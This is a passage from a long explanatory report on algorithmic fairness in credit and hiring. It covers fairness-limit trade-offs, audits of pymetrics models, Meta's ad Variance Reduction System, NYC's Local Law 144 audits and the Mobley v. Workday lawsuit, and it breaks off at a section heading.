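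The comparison counts only the second round, so it leaves out the lender's first-round losses on the extra loans. A lender would want to know whether the later gains cover those losses and how many borrowers return. The model also assumes that a borrower whose score rises after repaying a loan has become more likely to repay the next one. If repayment only reveals that she was already reliable, the lender has learned about her but has not lowered her risk of default.

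Valdrighi and colleagues warn that accuracy can be a misleading measure of these gains. In one test, a default could lower a borrower's score, but nothing could raise it. Lending to more Black applicants then made the group less creditworthy, yet the lender's accuracy improved because it refused more people who would have defaulted. A measure based on profit from the loans it made did not improve.

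### How both groups can lose

A tighter limit can reduce approvals in both groups. Suppose the invented lender uses one threshold for everyone and must cut the gap between the groups' selection rates from 20 percentage points to 10. If it raises the threshold from 60% to 75%, it might approve 400 people in A and 300 in B. This narrows the gap to 10 points, but both groups get fewer loans than before.

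Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that something similar can happen with a common type of model, the linear support vector machine. It separates predicted successes from predicted failures with a straight line, or a flat surface when there are many inputs. If a fairness limit already affects the model's decisions, there is always some amount of further tightening that makes the model's fit worse and benefits neither group. In some cases, both groups get fewer approvals.

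The limit they studied helps explain why. Developers often replace a fairness criterion with an approximation that is easier to optimize. Their approximation limits how strongly group membership is related to people's distance from the line between acceptance and refusal. Moving the line closer to someone far on the refused side counts as progress even though she is still refused. Meanwhile, people near the line can end up on the wrong side of it, whichever group they belong to.

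The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Hu and Chen demonstrate them on census income records and say that their analysis extends to other models trained in a similar way. A lender that could set a separate threshold for each group would have less trouble, since it could approve more people in group B without changing its decisions for group A.

Hu and Chen also measure welfare by the share of a group that the model approves, so even a loan that ends in default counts as a benefit. Liu and colleagues count such a loan as a harm. When the lender raised its threshold to 75%, it stopped lending to people with scores between 60% and 75%. Both groups lost by Hu and Chen's measure, but the people refused loans who had scores below two-thirds were better off by Liu and colleagues' measure. Judging whether a fairness limit helped a group therefore requires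 deciding how bad a default is compared with a refusal.

Hu and Chen suggest making that kind of judgment explicit. They show that any set of decisions is optimal for some set of weights on different people's welfare. A regulator could work backward from a lender's decisions to the weights they imply, then ask whether anyone would defend those weights. The weights are similar to the $25 price implied by the invented lender's limit, except that each person has their own.

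### What limits have cost lenders

In all these examples, the lender gives up some profit, and the amount depends heavily on which fairness limit applies. In Hardt and colleagues' simulation, requiring equal selection rates cost the lender far more than requiring equal opportunity. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compared the profit and fairness of different methods on seven real credit datasets instead of one set of scores.

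More recent figures suggest that a limit near four-fifths can reduce a model's performance only slightly. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who didn't default above a random one who did, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

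| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

None of the models used sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity as inputs, but the logistic regression still had an impact ratio well below 0.8 for a marginalized group. The neural network predicted better but had a wider gap. *Adversarial debiasing*, like Upstart's preferred search, uses a second model to detect group differences in the first. The debiased model beat logistic regression on both predictive performance and impact ratio. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced AUC by 1.1 points.

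Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. For this lender, that seems right if the alternative is an old-fashioned scorecard. A lender that already uses the neural network would lose 2.7 points of AUC by switching to the debiased model, but it would care more about the effect on profit. AUC covers every pair of good and bad borrowers, including pairs far from the threshold whose treatment would never change. A small fall in a performance measure can also come with a larger fall in profit, as it did with the invented lender's reweighted model.

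Readers also can't tell from an AUC and an impact ratio who lost out from the improvement. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.84 if the lender raises the disadvantaged group's approval rate by a quarter, or if it cuts everyone else's by a fifth. For readers to distinguish these cases, the lender needs to publish each group's approval rate before and after the change, along with its profit and the share of new borrowers who default.

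### Better information about thin files

The trade-off is less severe when the lender can find more good borrowers in the group it approves less often. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically under-served groups. Most of the extra noise came from the credit files, not the scoring formula. Many people in these groups have *thin files*, with few past loans or payments for any formula to use.

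When a model has little data about people, it gives them similar scores in the middle of the range. Suppose 80 people in group B score 50% for this reason, and their rent and phone records would show that 40 have an 85% chance of repaying and 40 have a 15% chance. With those records, the lender can approve the first 40 and earn an average of $125 per loan, or $5,000 in all. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.73, and group B's average credit score goes up by nearly 14 points instead of 12. Forcing the lender to approve all 80 without the records would have cost it $4,000 and reduced the gain in scores to 9 points.

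The records are worth buying for these applicants if they cost less than $62.50 per person. A fairness limit would make the records worth more, which is the incentive Hardt and colleagues hoped for.

Blattner and Nelson estimated how better information would affect disparities in the US mortgage market. They built an economic model in which lenders know more about some groups than others, then made the credit scores equally precise for everyone. In this hypothetical market, disparities in approval rates fell by about half, as did disparities in misallocated credit, which arise when loans go to the wrong people.

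More data can also reduce approvals. If the 80 people had scored 65% on their thin files, the lender would have approved all of them, then refused some after seeing the new records. Noise hurts a group most when its typical applicant falls below the threshold, because applicants who are above it then need detailed records to show that they are.

### Exploration in hiring

If an employer has rarely hired from certain colleges and no one has records to sell it, it can learn how their graduates perform only by hiring some of them. An ordinary model ranks applicants by predicted performance, so it keeps selecting people similar to those the employer has hired before.

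*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) develops a résumé-screening algorithm that selects applicants by an *upper confidence bound*, an optimistic estimate of how likely they are to be hired. Between two applicants with the same predicted chance, it picks the one whose estimate is less certain. It then adds the results to its data and updates its estimates before the next round.

Suppose the call centre has interviewed 100 people with a familiar background and hired 40, and has interviewed 20 with an unfamiliar background and hired 7. The hiring rates are 40% and 35%, so an ordinary model ranks the first group higher. But the second rate is less certain because it is based on fewer interviews. Adding one standard error, a measure of uncertainty, gives about 45% for the first group and 46% for the second, so the exploring algorithm selects people from the second group for interviews.

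If the employer interviews 20 more of them and hires 11, the group's rate rises to 45% and an ordinary model would now select it too. If the employer hires only 5, the rate falls to 30% and the optimistic estimate to 37%, so the algorithm goes back to the first group. In that case, the employer has made about three fewer hires than it would have expected from interviewing 20 familiar applicants.

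*Hiring as Exploration* reports results suggesting that the algorithm, which has no diversity target, can still give more opportunities to groups that are rare in a firm's data, because it often has the least information about those applicants. It gives people a chance to show what they can do, but unlike a fairness limit, it stops choosing a group that does badly, whatever the impact ratio. It also learns from the firm's hiring decisions, so if interviewers are biased against a group, the algorithm will learn that members of that group are seldom hired.

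Exploration is probably easier to justify for interviews than for loans. An unsuccessful interview takes an hour or two of the employer's and the applicant's time. A lender that explores has to make loans to people who may not repay, and a default harms the borrower as well as the lender.

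## Whether limits met in training hold in use

A hiring model that meets a fairness limit in testing can still break it with real applicants. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from pymetrics, a US company that sold hiring models to large employers. Outside researchers have studied how pymetrics applied a fairness limit before releasing its models and what the models did with about four million real applications.

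### A limit on which models to release

In a brochure for employers, pymetrics (2023) said it removed bias from each of its algorithms to comply with federal guidelines. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. The models used data on how people played, so nobody won or lost.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built a model for each job:

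1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best performers in the job played the games.
2. pymetrics trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The model did not use race or sex.
3. pymetrics tested candidate models on a separate sample, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex. The sample had equal numbers from each group.
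4. It released the most accurate model that recommended every group at no less than four-fifths of the rate of the most recommended group. If no model passed, it released none.

This is a hard constraint, though it applies when choosing between models, not when fitting each one. It matters because a model that selects people who resemble current staff may favor whichever group most of the staff belong to.

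In the summer of 2020, Wilson and colleagues audited how pymetrics built its hiring models. They read the code behind seven finished models and had the full data for one of them. The code applied the four-fifths test correctly. When they fed it deliberately skewed data about an employer's staff, they couldn't get a biased model past the test. A data scientist could have released a model without running the test, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague.

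pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees are among the paper's authors, although the outside auditors kept control of the findings. The two sides agreed to leave out combinations of race and sex, and the company's later checks on real applicants. The auditors also couldn't directly check whether the test sample resembled the people who would apply for each job.

The sample had about 2,000 people from each of five racial groups, so a measured ratio of 0.80 would usually be within 0.06 of the true ratio. A model that passed should therefore have had a ratio close to 0.8 or higher among applicants, as long as they resembled the sample.

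### What the models did with real applicants

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, pymetrics's models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers were likely to reject the rest without anyone reading their applications.

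The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
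| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Of the 772 positions tested, 82 had adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Yet every group passes the four-fifths rule when all the positions are pooled. Averaging the ratios over positions gives a lower figure for Black applicants, 0.84, which also passes.

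Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of their study, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. One model recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and another recommends 40 Black and 70 white applicants for the finance job. The pooled recommendation rates are 55% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.92, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.57.

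The results for separate positions are the better test of whether the limit held, because pymetrics applied the limit to each model and the 1978 guidelines also apply job by job. A high selection rate for Black applicants under the warehouse model also does not help a Black applicant whom the finance model rejects.

The models failed by wide margins. If they had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications, or 29%. The test sample's margin of error is too small to explain that gap.

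The study doesn't show that the limit was useless, because nobody knows what the ratios would have been without it, and about nine in ten of the tested positions had no adverse impact that the researchers could establish. They had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the work, so they can't say whether the models were valid or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They also couldn't see whom the employers finally hired. Other vendors assess résumés or videos instead of game results, and their outcomes could be better or worse.

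### Why the limit might have failed

Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics developed each model, so they can't say why some positions failed. The most likely cause is probably that the applicants differed from the test sample. Suppose the call centre's model recommends 80% of people who have done phone work and 40% of people who haven't, regardless of group. In the test sample, half of each group has done phone work, so the model recommends 60% of both groups and the ratio is 1.0. When the call centre advertises the job, three-quarters of the applicants from group A have done phone work but only a quarter of those from group B. The model now recommends 70% of A and 50% of B, and the ratio is 0.71, though the model has not changed.

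pymetrics drew its test sample from people who had applied for other jobs, at other companies and often in other countries. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias tests could be flawed if this sample was unrepresentative. They found some reassurance in its size and variety, but a sample can be diverse overall and still look nothing like the applicants for one finance job in London.

pymetrics said that it tested released models again on real applicants and replaced any that failed. This is the right remedy for a changing pool of applicants. However, it was outside the scope of the audit, and the first applicants to a failing model would already have had their answers.

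One of the seven models that Wilson and colleagues examined came from an employer that had requested extensive changes to the bias testing, and the researchers don't vouch for customized models.

#### Missing and guessed group data

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues think their figures are therefore too low, because they couldn't count affected applicants who gave no answer or test positions where too few people gave one. They are right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race play the games differently from people who don't.

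When companies guess people's race, wrong guesses tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. If a random 20% of the people it places in each group belong to the other, it will measure approval rates of 56.4% for A and 45.6% for B. The measured ratio is 0.81, so the lender would appear to meet a minimum of 0.80.

#### Combinations of groups

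A model can meet separate limits on race and sex and still disadvantage a group defined by both. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply from each of two racial groups, A and B, and the call centre's model recommends 60 men and 40 women from A, and 40 men and 60 women from B. It recommends half of the applicants of each sex and half of each racial group, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. But women in A are only two-thirds as likely to be recommended as men in A.

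pymetrics told its auditors that it was interested in testing combinations. But regulators didn't require this, and the company worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could lead to legal disputes. In its real applicant data, 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their own combination of race and sex. Combinations can't be the main explanation for the failures, though, because the gaps already appear when the researchers look at race alone.

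#### Small numbers

Chance can also push the ratio of two groups' recommendation rates for a position below four-fifths. Suppose a model would recommend 58% of people from each group in the long run, and 30 people from each group apply. On average it would recommend about 17 from each, but 18 from group A and 14 from group B would be enough to fail. The chance that B's rate falls below four-fifths of A's is about 15%. With 300 applicants from each group, this would almost never happen.

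Bommasani and colleagues guard against chance results by requiring statistical significance. Before they corrected for testing hundreds of positions, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. The correction reduced that to 10.6% and is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags, or about four of the 82. The true number of false alarms may be somewhat higher, because they compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and the top group's result is often partly luck. Even so, chance can't account for most of the 82.

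A strict test also misses real gaps. With 30 applicants from each group, a difference of seven recommendations is usually too small to be significant. If a model's true recommendation rates were 58% for A and 43.5% for B, a ratio of 0.75, the test would detect the gap only about one time in five. This partly explains why the positions with established adverse impact received so many applications. Some positions with few applications probably had equally large gaps that nobody could confirm.

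#### What happens after the model

Even if a limit holds for the model's recommendations, it doesn't bind the people who use them. If the model recommends applicants from group B at 0.9 times group A's rate, and managers then hire recommended applicants from B at 0.85 times the rate for A, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. The whole process therefore fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it.

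### Meta's correction during delivery

A company can also measure the gap and keep correcting it while its system is running. Meta has done this with housing ads on Facebook and its other platforms since 2023. The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms used protected characteristics to help decide who saw housing ads. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* summarizes the settlement, under which Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

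The system compares two sets of people for each ad: those who could have seen it, given the advertiser's choices, and those who did. Both are weighted by the number of ads people see. Meta's measure of the gap, which it calls variance, is

½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, which is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Ads compete in an automatic auction each time a user is about to see one. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

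The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets that rose in stages. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, covers May to August 2024. The table shows the share of housing ads with more than 1,000 views that stayed within each limit in that report and in Guidehouse's first report, from June 2023.

| Limit on variance | First target | First result | Later target | Result, May–August 2024 |
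|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and where people live. Guidehouse tested the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a group. Guidehouse judged Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

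Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without relying on Meta's figures. They bought pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and college courses, and labeled one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. In the 18 pairs they ran to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% in every pair with the system off, and below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 with it on.

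This is good evidence that the system changes who sees an ad, although the exact figures somewhat overstate how well it works. Imana and colleagues didn't know Meta's baseline for each audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to be fairly close to the estimate.

Imana and colleagues found a much weaker effect for job and credit ads, to which Meta extended the system though no court required it to. When they labeled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users, compared with 55% to 60% when they labeled it as a job or credit ad and 60% to 65% with the system off. They used only one ad for this comparison, with three audiences, but the result suggests that the target set for the system mattered as much as the software.

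Meeting the target with Meta's system also cut an ad's reach by about 10% on average and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by about 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, the system leveled down by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system.

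A company can meet the target without giving more people a chance to see an ad, because the settlement counts views instead of people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero. The settlement also weights small and large ads equally. Using data on political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if the 19% of ads allowed to miss the 10% race limit were the largest ones, they could account for 79% of all views, though they don't claim that Meta did this.

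The court's oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026. In August 2026, Meta's instructions for advertisers still treated housing as a special category, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' public pages. That doesn't establish that the system still meets its old targets, which outsiders had tracked mainly through the settlement's reports. The system worked less well for ads without a court-enforced target, so its performance on housing ads may have slipped.

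### A bias that changed direction

Amsterdam tried out a fairness correction before relying on it. The city's Smart Check model scored welfare applications to help staff decide which ones to investigate for errors or fraud. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, an early version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and most of the difference disappeared in their tests.

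In 2023 Amsterdam ran the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also not clearly better than the city's own staff, and the city abandoned the project.

The reversal may have the same cause as the call centre's, since people applying for welfare may differ from the people the city had investigated in the past. But chance could also have played a part, because only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged, and dividing those by nationality or sex leaves small groups. The pilot can't separate these explanations, but it did let the city find the problem before the model had scored everyone who applied.

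### Language models that read résumés

Some employers now use a general-purpose language model to read résumés and recommend whom to interview. They don't train the model themselves, so the easiest way to reduce bias is to add an instruction not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested whether such instructions work by giving models résumés that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race or sex.

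In a simple test, the instructions removed the bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The gaps favored Black over white applicants and women over men. An employer that checked its instructions only in the simple test would have missed these gaps, and one that looked only for bias against Black applicants might have missed them too.

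Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and set them to a neutral value while the models read résumés. The gaps fell to below 2.5% in every setting they tried, and usually below 1%, with little loss in the models' other abilities. They had found the patterns using simple artificial examples, so in this case the correction carried over to conditions it was not designed for. An employer can make this change only with access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't give.

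The tests used models from 2025 and invented applicants, so they are weak evidence about the hiring systems of late 2026. They also don't measure an impact ratio, because a model that treats identical résumés identically can still recommend one group much less often if its members' real résumés show less experience or different schools. An employer has to calculate its ratio from the people who actually apply.

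## Whether audits find and correct discrimination

New York City has required employers to have the impact ratios of their hiring software checked since July 2023.

### What New York City requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median.

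The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

The law requires employers to post the ratio between groups' recommendation rates, even when it is 1.0, but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool recommends women at half the rate of men complies by posting that figure.

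### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the job market.

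Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, violate the rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

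For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Much of the gap between this figure and nine in 386 could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios. If an audit had 30 ratios, each with an independent nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, there would be about an even chance that at least one was.

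### Why publication may change little

An employer with a bad result has a good reason not to post it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A disparate-impact case could cost far more, and a posted ratio of 0.6 gives a plaintiff much of the evidence for the first step of one.

Suppose 100 employers each audit one hiring tool, and half of the tools fail the four-fifths rule. If 40 employers with good results publish them but only five with bad results do, 89% of the published audits will show a tool that passes. Someone who read all of them would badly overestimate how many tools pass.

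The law is also supposed to help applicants choose where to apply, but an applicant who finds a ratio of 0.75 doesn't know whether the employer's human reviewers would treat her group better or worse than the tool does. The law doesn't require the employer to fix the tool.

Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, and having employers file their audits in one place. A minimum would make the audit close to a hard constraint. But if employers could still decide whether the law covers them, a minimum would probably give those with bad results another reason to decide that it doesn't.

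The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to see how it handled complaints, and 75% of them never reached the right department.

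Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducted a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

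The 17 problems concerned things like data quality, the auditor's independence and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The city could correct all of them without making any hiring tool less discriminatory.

### How an auditor's choices affect the result

An auditor who follows the rules can still reach very different figures for the same tool. Suppose the call centre has 200 applicants from each of two groups and interviews the 40 with the highest scores. If 26 are from group A and 14 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54. But if 104 applicants in A and 96 in B score above the median, an audit summary that compares those shares would show a ratio of 0.92. The share of each group above the median is a poor measure of who gets an interview when only the top tenth do.

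The rules also let an employer use an audit that pools data from other employers that use the same tool. Suppose those employers had 10,000 applicants from each group and selected 60% of A and 57% of B. An auditor who added the call centre's interviews to theirs would calculate a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Pooling data from different jobs can also hide a gap, as it did with pymetrics's models.

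When an employer has too little data of its own, its auditor may use test data instead, as about 16% of the audit reports did. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are the same on average for every group, even if the real tool's scores are not.

Missing data leave even more room for error. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Let *n* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *k* the number of them that the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between

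*k*/(*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 120 of the 200 applicants known to be in group A and 108 of the 200 known to be in group B. The ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their group. If they all belonged to B and the tool rejected them, B's rate would be 43% and the ratio 0.72. If they all belonged to B and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.05.

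Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

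An auditor also has to choose which stage of hiring to test. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. An analyst at the agency turns each vacancy into search terms, searches a database run by the company TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then decides whom to hire. The data contained about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

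Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when the vacancies were separated by salary and working hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
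| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, so the women's rate was also below four-fifths of the men's. An auditor who compared only registrations and hires would have missed all of these disparities.

The most extreme gap is the absence from the data of people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labor force. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed their records. No impact ratio shows this gap, because the ratios cover only people in the data.

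The gaps in shortlisting don't prove that anyone discriminated. The data don't cover candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell how much of each gap came from the candidates, the software or the analysts. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. About 24% of the records were missing gender, and many records must also have been missing salary, because men's shortlisting rate was lower in every salary band than overall.

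The hiring figure is also weaker than it looks, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect information on what employers do with its shortlists. The gap looks larger under the four-fifths rule than under some other measures. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the analysts passed over 92.6% of women and 90.5% of men, a difference of only about two percentage points.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, falling from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits, but the data support this recommendation. Monitoring would also produce results sooner, as hers came out nearly four years after the last decisions in the data.

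### What outsiders can prove

Barcelona Activa gave Galdón-Clavell its records, and the monitor who examined Upstart's lending model did so with the company's agreement. A rejected applicant who sues usually lacks such cooperation and may not be able to afford to train a less discriminatory alternative herself.

Cen and colleagues propose estimating whether such an alternative exists without building it. They measure a model's performance by its *loss*, which is lower when its predicted probabilities are closer to what happened. The *Pareto frontier* is a curve showing the lowest loss that a model of a given size can achieve at each gap in selection rates. If the company's model lies above the curve, another model could have a smaller gap without a higher loss.

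Tracing the curve for a large model would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derived a *scaling law*, a formula for how the curve shifts as models and datasets grow. The plaintiff can train as few as seven small models, use them to estimate the formula's unknown numbers, and calculate the curve for a model as large as the company's.

Suppose a plaintiff trains three sizes of model, each ten times as large as the last. At a gap of 10 percentage points, their lowest losses are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.44. The improvement halves at each step, so the next two sizes should reach 0.42 and 0.41. If the company's model is the largest of these sizes and has a loss of 0.43 and a gap of 20 points, a model with half the gap and a lower loss probably exists. (The numbers are invented, and the real formula is more complicated.)

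The formula gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss, so if its assumptions hold, the true frontier is at least as good as the estimate. A plaintiff needs a bound in this direction to argue that a better model was possible. In simulations, the scaling law also worked when some of the assumptions were false.

This is a promising answer to the problem of cost, but it is far from ready for use in court. Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data and only for equal selection rates. The plaintiff also still needs the company to provide a small sample of its training data and estimates of the sizes of its model and dataset. Title VII refers to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt, and a court might not accept a point on a curve as such a practice.

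### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software shows how slow litigation can be. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

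So far the court has ruled on whether and how the case can proceed, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in the latest ruling, in June 2026, the judge kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters there.

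The plaintiffs now want to represent applicants nationwide in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. Workday says that employers made the decisions, that they choose which features to turn on, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

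That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Most job applications fail, so applicants would report rejection and silence from both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection more likely for some groups. A better test would compare rejection rates by group, with and without the software.

The plaintiffs can't easily do that for age. According to Workday, their expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained don't include it. The age claim has drawn thousands of people, but nobody has yet shown the court an impact ratio for it. Audits under Local Law 144 would not have produced one either, because they cover only race and sex.

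On March 9, 2027, about four years after Mobley sued, the judge will hear arguments only on whether applicants can sue as a group. The proposed classes cover six years of applications. If the plaintiffs eventually win, many will have found other work or left the job market long before.

### The Earnest settlement

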